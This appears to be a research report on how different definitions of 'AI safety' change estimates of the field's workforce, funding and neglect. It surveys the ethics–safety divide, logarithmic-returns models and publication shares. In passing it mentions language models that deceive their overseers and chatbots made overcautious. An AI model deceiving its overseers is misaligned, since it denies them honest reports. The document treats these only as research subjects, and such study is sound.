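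Their reply helps a funder choose between projects, but a funder who wants to know how many people already study deceptive models would learn almost nothing from a total that also included every fairness researcher. Subtotals by subject would fix this under any definition. They are necessary even under a narrow one, because its total still combines deception with interpretability, policy work and much else.

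A third way to draw the boundary is by type of system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) covers technical research, mainly on general-purpose AI such as language models, and excludes policy research. This scope extends beyond extreme risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes methods for studying "present harmful impacts" and draws attention to the rise in sexual images made of people without their consent.

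### Four test cases

The table applies five definitions to four kinds of work. The catastrophic column uses the rival definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe, which is close to Hilton's. Several answers are inferences from general rules, because most of the definitions were not written with these cases in mind.

| Work | Any harm (Harding and Kirk-Giannini) | Catastrophic harm only | Traditional safety science | ETO | General-purpose AI (Singapore, 2025) |
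|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring-bias audit | If it is research | No | No | If it is research | Depends on the system |
| Privacy-preserving training | Yes | No | No | Mostly no | Depends on the system |
| Explanation tool for loan officers | Depends on its purpose | No | No | Yes | Depends on the system |
| Interpretability to detect deception | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |

Discrimination in hiring is clearly a harm, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini include proposals for auditing in the research that their definition covers. But they are defining a field of research, and an auditor who repeatedly runs a standard hiring-bias test for different employers isn't obviously doing research. Their argument supports including papers about auditing in a count of safety papers. It gives much weaker support for counting the roughly 4,500 people at Britain's specialised assurance companies as safety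 staff, and none for including vendors' revenue in an estimate of the field's size. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would have excluded even a research paper if its lessons applied only to recruitment.

A hospital can add random noise while training a model so that nobody can work out from the model whether a particular patient's record was in the data. The Safety Conception includes this kind of privacy-preserving training because it prevents a privacy harm. ETO excludes most such research from its total of about 56,000 articles, and nobody has published how many articles including it would add. Including privacy work could increase a count of companies more than including fairness work would, since twice as many companies in the AI Index survey were working on privacy as on fairness.

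A bank might give its loan officers software that shows why a model recommended refusing an applicant. If the bank wants officers to catch bad refusals, the Safety Conception includes the tool because it is meant to prevent harm. If the bank only wants to give applicants the reasons they are owed, Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow that the tool may fall outside the definition, because transparency can be valuable even when it prevents no harm. ETO avoids the question by including explainability research whatever its purpose.

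Almost everyone counts interpretability research aimed at detecting deception as AI safety. The exception is traditional safety science, which would probably include it if the model controlled hospital equipment, but not if the concern were a future superintelligence. The choice of definition still affects the count, because much interpretability research never mentions deception. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety class in the 2026 conference tracker, and an analyst who accepted only papers with a stated link to extreme risk could exclude a large part of it.

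The hypothetical organisation of 100 staff from the start of the report shows the combined effect. It had 15 FTE testing models for deception and 30 people working on audits, explanation tools and privacy. Suppose that ten of the 30 do each kind of work, and that the deception tests rely on interpretability. The AI safety count is then 15 FTE under the catastrophic definition, 0 to 15 under traditional safety science, 25 to 35 under ETO's boundary, 25 to 45 under the Safety Conception, and 15 to 45 under the Singapore scope.

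ETO's boundary and the Safety Conception can both give a count of 35 people but classify 20 people differently. If the audits count as research and the explanation tool exists only to give applicants their reasons, the Safety Conception includes the ten privacy researchers and excludes the ten people who build explanation tools, while ETO's rules do the reverse.

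## Why members of each community object to being counted together

Many of the ethics researchers whom a broad count would add to the AI safety field don't want to be included, and many people already in the field don't want to include them. Newcomers can miss this. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a talk that the quantum-computing expert Scott Aaronson gave in November 2022, soon after he began a year at OpenAI working on safety. Aaronson said that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms, but had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

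Some of their objections, if correct, would rule out a combined total altogether. Others only require whoever publishes a total to show its parts.

### Separate histories

In *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023), the linguist Emily Bender objected to journalists who described AI ethics and AI safety as two halves of a divided movement. In her view, there was no schism because the two groups had never formed one community. Of the two lines of work, she considered only the research on harms that automated systems already cause to be scholarship. She thought the press had paired the groups partly because both were competing for policymakers' attention.

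The early record mostly supports her account of the history. The fairness workshops grew out of worries about discrimination in big data, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky were writing about machines that did not yet exist. The fear of losing control of machines is also much older than either community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned of catastrophe as machines became more efficient and worked at a higher psychological level.

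Alondra Nelson, who wrote with Lazar in favour of a sociotechnical approach, remembers the history differently. She told Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, that academics and then technology companies' trust and safety teams were the first to work out what safe algorithmic systems would require, and that their idea of safety was always broad. In her account, the British government narrowed the term in 2023 when it set up an institute for advanced AI, while American policy kept the older meaning, which covered fraud against the elderly and the surveillance of workers.

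Nelson and Bender both criticize the narrow definition, but their histories support opposite ways of counting. If Nelson is right, a broad count restores the original field, whereas on Bender's account it combines two fields that were never one. Nelson's history is more accurate about what people studied than about what they called it. People studied algorithmic harms before 2023, but Albergotti writes that, until recently, those who worked on bias and surveillance saw themselves as belonging to entirely separate fields.

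Bender's objection mainly affects claims about growth. The combined number of fairness and alignment papers has risen each year since 2014, but one field may account for most of the increase. Her argument does not rule out the fields merging later.

Bender (2026) has since raised a more basic objection. She argues in *Artificial Intelligence* that people use "AI" as if it referred to a coherent set of technologies, when it does not. A statistical model that scores loan applicants and a chatbot that writes software may have little in common beyond the name. If so, the shared label "AI" is a weak reason to count a researcher who studies bias together with one who studies deception. The objection also applies within each community, since fairness researchers study both kinds of system.

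### Values and the "TESCREAL bundle"

Timnit Gebru, the best-known critic of AI safety from the ethics side, objects to what she thinks its leading figures want. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team until 2020, when she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned. According to TIME's *Timnit Gebru*, the paper traced the models' biases to a choice of speed over safety. So Gebru does not object to the word "safety" in its ordinary sense.

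Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out the objection in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements that expect technology to transform humanity or give great moral weight to the far future. At a Truthdig event, *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they said they coined it because people such as Bostrom had ties to several of these movements, and listing them all for every name in the paper had become unmanageable. Gebru said she was mainly interested in the connection with eugenics.

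In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, Gebru and Torres say that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system built for a specific application, but can't properly test an undefined system such as AGI for safety. They argue that much of the motivation for treating AGI as an unquestioned goal comes from a moral framework rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and that its discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people building AGI. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while their makers use the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

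Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative, since it covers a loosely connected group of beliefs. This doubt is fair when the label is applied to a whole field. Bostrom's links to several movements are evidence about him and his circle, but they are weak evidence about the views of a doctoral student who studies reward hacking because her supervisor had a grant for it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list oversimplified stories that persist when the two sides avoid each other, including that all safety researchers are committed to strong longtermism and that AI ethics is only about algorithmic fairness.

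A person could reject everything Gebru and Torres say about ideology and the history of eugenics and still accept their engineering argument, that nobody knows how to certify a system with no defined purpose. Many safety researchers would accept it too, and would give it as a reason for their own work.

Sorting people by values would be an impractical way to count them. Staff pages list job titles and papers describe methods, but few mention longtermism. An analyst would need to survey people's beliefs, and would probably find many in both communities who took the job for ordinary reasons.

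### Borrowed legitimacy

Ethics researchers also have reason to worry about how others would use a combined total. If a newspaper reports that 10,000 people work on "AI safety", and most of them audit hiring software, readers may conclude that 10,000 experts are worried about extinction. Counting the auditors would then make a cause that many of them reject appear to have more support.

Gebru raised a related complaint in Wired in November 2022, just after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. In *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of 'AI Safety'*, she argued that the movement's donors had financed companies that warned of dangerous AI while racing to build it. On this view, a safety researcher at such a company helps make the race respectable and should not be counted as part of the remedy.

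This is one of the few objections that anyone can apply to a staff list. McAleese's 2025 tally includes 105 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Removing them would reduce his total by 9%, from 1,109 to 1,004. That is nearly twice the reduction from removing the four ethics organisations, and it would be larger still with Glass.ai's higher count of laboratory staff.

Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, examined how the community acquired its influence. They call it an epistemic community, meaning one with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and they analysed four of its activities:

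- online forums and career advice, which bring people in and keep them in touch
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive and what it might do
- research papers on AI safety
- prize competitions

They imagine a typical career path in which a computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models at a technology company. Members now work throughout industry, universities and policy organisations, so their ideas continue to influence public debate. The FTX Future Fund's grants sped this up in 2022, and the community continued after the fund ended.

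The paper deliberately doesn't study AI ethics in any depth, so it can't show that safety researchers are more closed or more dependent on friendly donors than ethics researchers are. It also doesn't try to measure the safety community's size, but its description shows how far a count of the community would differ from a count of research on the subject. A count of the community would include forecasters, career advisers and the hypothetical graduate who builds language models at work and reads safety papers in her spare time, but not the Bosch engineers whose papers on unreliable sensors ETO counts as safety research.

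*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) responds to the same study by Ahmed and colleagues with a proposed code of conduct. Its summary of the study highlights a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, the large policy influence of a fairly small group, and the danger that everyone comes to think alike. The code would require researchers to share their materials and disclose the results of adversarial testing, so that outsiders could check their claims. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a milder version of the criticism, arguing that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

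Some of the best evidence that the AI safety community borrowed legitimacy comes from inside it. *Alignment and Safety Part One*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI Safety Institute, says that people concerned with existential risk adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. In the author's view, they were trying to make their concern respectable by broadening it to include problems such as self-driving car crashes, and they partly succeeded. This is one participant's interpretation, and the legitimacy in this case came from ordinary engineering. People later talked of "short-term safety" as a category that included fairness and transparency as well as self-driving cars, although the essay describes those fields as almost entirely separate.

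Some on the other side make the same accusation in reverse. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti that most people in AI bias had been scornful of extinction risk. He guessed that they were broadening every term for work against extinction in order to kill that work. The investor Mike Solana, a frequent critic of content moderation, said the terms were being confused on purpose. Neither offered evidence of intent, and Bender's essay is a counterexample, since she rejected the shared label. The merger can't be giving each side legitimacy at the other's expense, but it may be reducing the legitimacy of both.

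### Objections from the existential-risk side

People worried about extinction mostly object that a shared label makes their problem harder to recognise. In *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (2022), written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano defines alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that are trying to do what their designers want. He cares about it mainly because he puts the risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10 to 20%.

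Companies can use alignment techniques to stop a chatbot from saying anything offensive. Christiano had no objection to that, and thought existing systems were useful for testing alignment methods. But he worried that companies would present bland, overcautious chatbots as the great success of alignment, and that people who disliked the chatbots would then turn against alignment as a whole. He wanted the public to be able to oppose a company's rules on sexual content, for example, and still agree that nobody should deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

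Readers' comments on the post show that the confusion had already begun. One wrote that alignment seemed to have turned into "forcing AI to express the correct politics". Another said that after Stability AI retrained its image generator on data without sexual content, people began buying hardware to train their own models. These are anecdotal examples of the backlash Christiano feared.

Other commenters questioned Christiano about concentrated power. One asked whether success at alignment, if alignment means doing what the designer wants, could leave a few companies with unprecedented control. Christiano expected competition to keep their profits reasonable. He thought that people who feared the uses of AI should oppose those uses, or AI development itself, rather than research that makes it controllable. The commenter was not persuaded, and suggested that a few developers could hold great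 cultural power even without high profits. This concern resembles Gebru and Torres's complaint about centralised power, so the disagreement over values doesn't always follow the boundary between the communities.

Christiano's distinction means that people's methods are a poor guide to whom to count. Two engineers at one company might both train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, one to make a model honest even about things its supervisors can't check, and the other to keep it from swearing. A narrow count would include only the first, but a team page would probably describe both as working on alignment.

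Casper, from the same community, replied in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near-term applications*. He agreed with Christiano that a backlash was a danger but thought neglecting present problems was a bigger cause of it. He argued that present harms matter in themselves and that solving them would teach useful lessons. Safe self-driving cars need reliable ways to detect unfamiliar situations, and laws against discriminatory AI could create legal obstacles to deploying more dangerous systems later. He also wanted allies outside the community, where several people had told him that its dismissive attitude made them hesitate to get involved.

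One commenter argued the opposite, that existential-risk researchers would do better to keep their distance from critics of bias. The commenter said these researchers most need to influence the engineers building AI, who often see such critics as scolds. Neither writer had measured how engineers or ethics researchers react. The better approach probably depends on whether the aim is to change a company's training methods or to pass a law.

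Casper's second reason implies that if work on discriminatory AI produces laws and tools that later reduce extreme risks, it should have a relevance weight above zero in a narrow staff count. Hilton's estimate of 400 effectively gave such indirect work a weight of zero. But weighting thousands of people at 5% can add as much to the count as weighting a few hundred at 100%, and nobody has a good way to choose between 1% and 5%.

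Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint from the technical side, which they call the scoping argument. Engineers find some ethics recommendations too general to carry out. For example, a programmer cannot tell from a call for "justice" which part of a model to change. This complaint is about whether the work is useful, not whether it belongs in the field. Using it to decide what to count would also exclude much of the governance research in McAleese's non-technical table.

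### Replacing the name

Some writers responded by dropping the name "safety". In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in *What does it mean for an AGI to be "safe"?* that he preferred to say he cared about "alignment", because people took "safety" to mean avoiding every risk or building something harmless but useless. He was also already losing faith in "alignment" and expected to need another word soon.

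By March 2023, a post published by MIRI was using the term "AI notkilleveryoneism", followed by "alignment" in brackets. The term was awkward but hard to confuse with work on fairness. A year later, Yudkowsky told Albergotti that he wanted one name for keeping AI from killing everyone and another for making sure that banks use it to lend fairly, because these are different risks and people should think about them differently. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute also asked for precision, saying that someone worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

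The new name did not spread far beyond the people who liked the joke, and the meanings of the older names kept shifting. *Alignment and Safety Part One* says its author wrote in a 2021 thesis that "alignment" had become more popular than "safety" and more specific to existential risk. More recently, a researcher told the author that he did alignment and not "that crazy safety stuff". The author thinks the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier. The essay also says that the Trump administration and technology interests have exploited the association between "safety" and "wokeness", which led some people to rebrand their work as "AI security".

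These changes make counts based on names unreliable over time. A search of job advertisements for "AI safety" in 2016 would have found a small group worried about superintelligence and a few people inspired by the cleaning robot. In 2024, the same search would have found content moderators. Albergotti reports, citing Wired, that Google had recently moved nine tenths of its Responsible Innovation Team, which worked on AI ethics, to Trust and Safety. Anyone counting by team name would have recorded the move as a loss for ethics and a gain for safety, even if nobody's daily work had changed.

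### The worry about a hidden shortage

The other practical fear is that a large total would reassure people who should be alarmed. Suppose a minister adds DSIT's 12,572 people in British AI assurance to McAleese's 1,109 and gets a safety workforce of 13,681. If half the people in McAleese's tally then left, the total would fall by only 4%, and hardly anyone would notice.

In the discussion of *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter made the opposite argument, suggesting that a single category would help the smaller group. The commenter reasoned that most people prefer to work on the safety of today's limited systems, but more of them may move towards AGI if they think of both as one field. This is plausible for an engineer who works on robustness, but less so for a specialist in employment law. The argument is also about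 what to call the field when recruiting, so an analyst could still report two subtotals even if recruiters advertise one field.

### Whether extreme risks distract from present harms

The most serious charge from the ethics side is that concern about extinction diverts limited talent, money and attention to an unlikely future catastrophe and away from people whom AI is harming now, many of them already marginalised. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument and describe the result as "deferred justice", because equality has to wait until the speculative risks are gone.

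The charge became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas report that some of the most deeply felt criticism came from researchers who were also trying to reduce AI's risks to society. These researchers thought the letter gave speculative dangers too much attention and disregarded the harm the industry was already causing. Their criticism is hard to reconcile with Roytburg and Miller's account, which cites broad support for the same pause as evidence of common ground between the communities.

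The objection in AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is about money and politics. The organisation, which campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, points to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, and to a British alignment project backed by governments and companies. It argues that when people treat superintelligence as humanity's destiny, controlling it comes to seem more urgent than democratic government, the environment or corporate accountability.

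Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Different groups saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or described its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about each type of risk.

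Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. Headlines about catastrophe made them more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about present harms. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so they would probably have detected a large effect. The simplest version of the distraction claim, that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about discrimination, looks wrong.

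The result is much weaker evidence about funding or policy. A person answering a survey can be very worried about two things at once, but a foundation with $10 million to give has to divide it among causes, and a parliamentary committee has to divide its limited time. Because Hoes and Gilardi chose which headlines people saw, their experiments could not detect any distraction that occurs when an editor drops a story about benefit claimants to make room for one about superintelligence. The experiments also measured the effects of brief exposure, not years of coverage.

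Public opinion may also matter little to the main funders. Most narrow safety money comes from a few very rich donors, and a survey of the public can't show what else they would have funded. Known ethics grants equal about 8% of narrow safety grants in 2026, but that gap alone doesn't show that safety funding displaced ethics funding. If Moskovitz would otherwise have given the money to global health, his safety grants took nothing from AI ethics. Foundations that favour ethics announced a larger pledge in 2025 than in 2023, while attention to extreme risks was growing, though they might have given even more without the competition.

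The critics have better examples in policy, such as the British institute's decision not to work on bias and the narrower second edition of the International AI Safety Report. In both cases, though, the work may have moved to other bodies rather than shrunk. A proper test would check whether work on present harms shrank as work on extreme risks grew, using one legislature's hearings or one funder's budget over several years.

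Anyone who takes the distraction claim seriously has a strong reason to reject a merged count. If a funder moves $10 million from fairness to alignment, a total that includes both does not change. A merged count would therefore hide both the ethics side's evidence for its complaint and the existential-risk side's shortage.

### Cooperation without a shared label

Others accept that the communities differ but think the hostility between them is wasteful. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that dividing the debate into two camps was a mistake. Research on making today's systems transparent and trustworthy could also help with more powerful ones, and the rules governments adopt now may shape how they respond to later systems. These connections support joint projects but don't require a joint headcount, just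 as a count of cardiologists doesn't include the engineers who work with doctors on heart valves.

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone questioned the two categories themselves. People who call a problem "long-term" may mean that it concerns future systems rather than present ones, that its effects will last a long time, that it is more speculative, or that it is more extreme. A problem often has some of these features but not others. The table applies these four dimensions to three examples that are not from the paper.

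| Work | Which systems | When the effects are felt | How certain | How extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing a hiring program for bias | Present | Now | Well established | Serious for individuals |
| Studying how recommendation systems change politics over decades | Present | Long-lasting | Disputed | Possibly very large |
| Testing a chatbot for deception that could matter in later models | Present, as a model of future ones | Mostly later | Speculative | Possibly catastrophic |

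All three researchers study systems that exist today, so a count based on the type of system would put them together. A count based on extremity would separate the first from the third, and the second would be debatable. An analyst who recorded all four answers for each project could produce either count from the same data, and readers could use the data to draw a different boundary. However, somebody would have to answer four questions about every project, and language models have already proved unreliable at judging relevance to existential risk.

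Bristow and colleagues (2023) also write of a perceived conflict between the communities, and describe them as overlapping. Adding separate counts of the two communities would therefore count some people twice, while assigning each person to only one would hide the researchers who connect them.

In *Bridging the gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas looked for agreement on policy. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same decision for different reasons. A fairness researcher and an alignment researcher might both want independent tests before a company releases a model, one because the model could discriminate and the other because it could deceive its overseers. They could sign the same proposal without settling which danger is worse. Their signatures would be evidence of political support for the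 proposal, but not evidence that they work in the same field. Such an agreement can easily fail when its text gives only one side's reasons, as the pause letter did.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways the two groups can relate: open confrontation, refusal to engage, "compartmentalized coexistence", and what they call critical bridging. In coexistence, the groups attend the same conference and divide the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that this politeness can be empty, because problems that need both groups can go unexamined and each may rediscover what the other already knows. In critical bridging, the groups would argue openly and design tests together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend starting with shared problems, and leave the question of how to join communities or worldviews to sociologists and anthropologists.

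Supporters of bridging the two communities criticise mere coexistence, which separate lists could encourage if a funder reads the two columns as a division of labour. A third column for joint work would reduce that risk. It would also let these supporters measure whether they are succeeding, which they can't do with a single merged total.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, includes both adjectives in its name. Roytburg and Miller published their study of the divide in its proceedings and addressed their call for shared research programmes and venues to its members. The association gives the two communities a place to meet, but it also makes them harder to count. Analysts have so far used FAccT and AIES to identify ethics papers, but a paper in this association's proceedings could belong to either community or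 both. Authors could solve this by stating which harms a paper addresses when they submit it.

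## How the boundary changes claims of neglect

People usually cite the size of the AI safety field to argue that it is neglected, and that an extra person should therefore make a bigger difference. Hilton, for example, was very unsure of his estimate of 400 people, but he was confident enough that the number was small to call the problem "highly neglected". An estimate of 13,000 would make that conclusion much harder to defend, though how much harder depends on how quickly the value of an extra person falls as a field grows, and on whether the people inside the wider boundary work on the same problem.

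### The logarithmic model

The usual model in effective altruism comes from Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, a post for the Global Priorities Project. He argued that in a field with many different problems, the benefits grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested:

B = k ln R + c

B is the total benefit, R is everything invested so far, k reflects how much the field's problems matter, and c is a constant. The benefit of one more unit of resources is k/R, so it halves each time R doubles.

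Cotton-Barratt credits an earlier version to Nicholas Rescher's 1978 book *Scientific Progress*. Rescher observed that first-rate discoveries had come at a steady pace while resources for science grew exponentially, and inferred that returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt reached the same prediction from theory before he found Rescher's work.

The theory, which Cotton-Barratt sets out in a companion post, assumes that problems vary enormously in difficulty and that the hard ones are no more valuable on average than the easy ones. A field might have twenty problems that each take a year of work, twenty that take ten years, and twenty that take a hundred. If researchers solve the easy ones first, each batch yields roughly the same benefit but takes ten times as much work as the one before.

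To apply the model to staff counts, analysts replace R with the number of people, N. If the field has 1,100 people, one more adds an expected value of k/1,100. Also counting the British AI assurance workforce, about 12,000 people by DSIT's count, brings the total to 13,100. One more person then adds k/13,100, about a twelfth as much.

That factor depends heavily on the model. Cotton-Barratt warns that the model fits the beginning and end of a field poorly, and cites work in which Roland Wagner-Döbler found a square-root pattern in young fields. With square-root returns, the extra person's value would fall by a factor of only about 3.5, and AI safety may well be young enough for this to apply. The model also assumes that no single discovery matters far more than the rest, but a general solution to alignment might.

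Replacing R with N adds another assumption, because R is cumulative and N counts staff on only one date. The replacement is harmless if both groups have grown at the same steady rate, since each group's past work is then the same multiple of its present staff. Nobody has shown that alignment research and AI assurance grew at the same rate.

The biggest assumption is that all 13,100 people are working through the same set of problems. People who audit hiring algorithms haven't solved any of the easy problems in detecting deceptive models, so for someone who wants to work on deception, the value of joining is still close to k/1,100, however many auditors there are.

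Widening the boundary adds problems as well as people, so k should rise along with N. If present harms matter as much in total as extreme risks, k doubles and the value of an extra person falls by a factor of 6 instead of 12. An analyst who adds the ethics workforce to N but still judges the field's importance by extinction alone will make it look less neglected than it is. The opposite error is to include every harm from AI in the problem's importance but count only alignment researchers as working on it.

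### Weighting people by relevance

A weighted total avoids having to choose between leaving the assurance workers out and counting them in full. The analyst multiplies each group's headcount by its relevance weight and adds the results:

weighted total = (w₁ × N₁) + (w₂ × N₂) + …

The table gives the core of 1,100 a weight of 100% and varies the weight of the 12,000 assurance workers. The last column uses the logarithmic model.

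| Weight of assurance workers | People added | Weighted total | Value of one more person, relative to the core alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1,100 | 100% |
| 1% | 120 | 1,220 | 90% |
| 5% | 600 | 1,700 | 65% |
| 9.2% | about 1,100 | about 2,200 | 50% |
| 25% | 3,000 | 4,100 | 27% |
| 100% | 12,000 | 13,100 | 8% |

If each British assurance worker counts as 1% of a full-time safety researcher, the whole workforce adds less to the total than plausible corrections for the university and company researchers missing from McAleese's tally. The workforce would double the core only at a weight of about 9%, which would mean that eleven people testing and certifying commercial AI do as much about extreme risks as one full-time safety researcher. That weight seems too high, because the workforce probably includes many people who mainly build AI.

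The weight needed to double the core changes if either headcount is wrong. If only the 4,500 or so people at specialised assurance companies count, they would need a weight of 24%. If the core is really 3,000 people, as Qureshi's "few thousand" suggests, all 12,000 would need a weight of 25%. But the assurance figure covers only one country, and a worldwide workforce several times as large would double the core at a much lower weight.

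### Leech's discount on academic work

The best-known attempt to assign a weight to a large group outside the field is Gavin Leech's *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a 2020 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Leech, then a PhD student, thought the usual claims of neglect ignored academics whose ordinary research was relevant to controlling advanced AI. His list of relevant subjects included parts of algorithmic fairness.

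He estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI, then calculated what share of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI work on making systems more capable, and S is the share on short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety, and SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with the long-term problem. Leech applied a further discount of 80%, counting a unit of this work as a fifth of a unit of work done explicitly on advanced AI.

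Some invented values show how the formula works. Suppose 80% of academic AI work is on capabilities and 2% on short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1) + (0.02 × 0.1), or 1%. For 90,000 academics, that is equivalent to 900 people, or 180 after the discount. This is more than the roughly 110 researchers Leech found in a 2019 review of explicit AI safety work, even though the academics are weighted at only 0.2% overall.

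Leech chose the weights himself. He said the models relied on his priors and that readers should put in their own before drawing conclusions. He set the 80% discount high because he wanted a lower bound on the academic contribution, and he left out industry and every academic field except computer science. Hilton later adapted the method for his own estimate and changed the proportions to fit his narrower definition, so those weights were also one person's judgement.

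Commenters disagreed widely about how large the discount should be. One thought that effective altruists had done about 70% of the valuable work, which implied a much bigger discount than 80%. In the invented example, if 110 people did 70% of the work, the 900 academics did as much as about 47 such people, which gives them a weight of about 5% instead of 20%. Another commenter would not have been surprised if research lost either 10% or 98% of its usefulness when its author wasn't thinking about extreme risks, so the same 900 people could count as 810 or as 18.

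Leech later wrote that he thought his numbers were wrong but his argument was sound, which seems about right. He also didn't think the argument changed the priority of AI safety, because even the larger field was tiny compared with investment in AI capabilities. Ben Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, pointed out that nearly every cause gets indirect help from neighbouring fields. Counting this help for AI safety but not for, say, pandemic preparedness would make AI safety look less neglected by comparison for no good reason. Another commenter observed that nobody considers animal welfare well staffed merely because many academics study animals.

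### "Only 400 people"

80,000 Hours still concludes that AI safety is neglected, although the figures it uses to support this have grown. Leech quotes the organisation as estimating in 2017 that fewer than 100 people were working on how to make AI safe. Its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* gave around 300 in 2022, Hilton raised this to 400, and Qureshi's 2026 article gives a few thousand.

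This may be consistent, since 400 and 4,000 could both be far too few. But the argument is incomplete unless somebody says how many would be enough. A reader asked Hilton whether the 400 should become 500 or 500,000. McAleese answered in October 2025 that a few thousand FTEs seemed like the minimum, judging by the resources similar problems had needed. His tally of 1,100 and the weighted total of 1,220 both fall short of that minimum, while the unweighted 13,100 exceeds it several times over. Qureshi's estimate may already meet it, although she cites the number as evidence of neglect.

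Hilton's figure is also easy to misquote. "Only 400 people work on AI safety" leaves out his restriction to direct work on existential risk, and it was false in 2023 under any definition that included fairness or ordinary robustness research. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside wrote in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that "very few people are working on AI risk reduction". The meaning is clear enough in a paper about catastrophe, but a reader who sees the sentence elsewhere could reasonably object that thousands of people work on reducing the risk of discrimination.

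Comparisons with other causes are just as sensitive to the boundary. *What do I mean by AI Safety?*, a personal introduction to the field, repeats an 80,000 Hours passage that compares the few thousand people working on AGI risks with the World Health Organisation's staff of over 8,000. With 13,100 people, AI safety would be larger than the World Health Organisation.

A small count is better evidence of neglect when it uses a broad definition. Glass.ai's deliberately broad search for Olson found only 373 full-time safety staff at four laboratories. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson remarked that they would fit on one transatlantic flight. A stricter definition would make the group smaller. The laboratories dispute the count.

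### The 1 to 3% of publications

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science* in May 2024, contains the most prominent paper count in this debate. It says that "only an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety" and concludes that humanity is putting far less into safety than into making AI more powerful. It cites two sources, which define safety differently.

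The low end comes from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* by Toner and Acharya (2022). Acharya is also an author of the *Science* paper. Toner and Acharya used a map that groups papers by their citations to find clusters with a substantial amount of work on robustness, interpretability or reward learning (teaching a system what people want instead of specifying it by hand). They found eight, containing 15,197 papers. This is 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers in all AI clusters, which they report as less than 1%.

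Their keywords included "explainability" and "transparency" but nothing on fairness or bias, so this estimate leaves out most of AI ethics. It doesn't measure work on extreme risks either, because the largest cluster, with 4,406 papers, is almost entirely about adversarial examples, such as a sticker that makes a car's software misread a stop sign. Toner and Acharya also found a cluster of 1,268 papers on superintelligence, AI risk and the future of AI, but left it out of the total because it wasn't mainly technical. They judged 41% of it relevant to AI safety, which would be about 520 papers, or 0.03% of AI research.

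Toner and Acharya sampled papers from each of the eight clusters and estimated that 62% to 96% were relevant to safety, depending on the cluster. Weighting the clusters by those estimates reduces the 15,197 papers to about 12,700, or 0.7% of the total. However, Toner and Acharya also expected that they had missed relevant papers in other clusters.

The high end rests on ETO's broad definition, which includes bias and explainability. The *Science* paper cites ETO's almanac as it stood in February 2024, and ETO's *The state of global AI research* put safety at 2% of AI research for 2017 to 2022. The source of the 3% is less clear. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues may have widened the range to allow for error, since the almanac's later data imply 3% only for 2019 to 2024.

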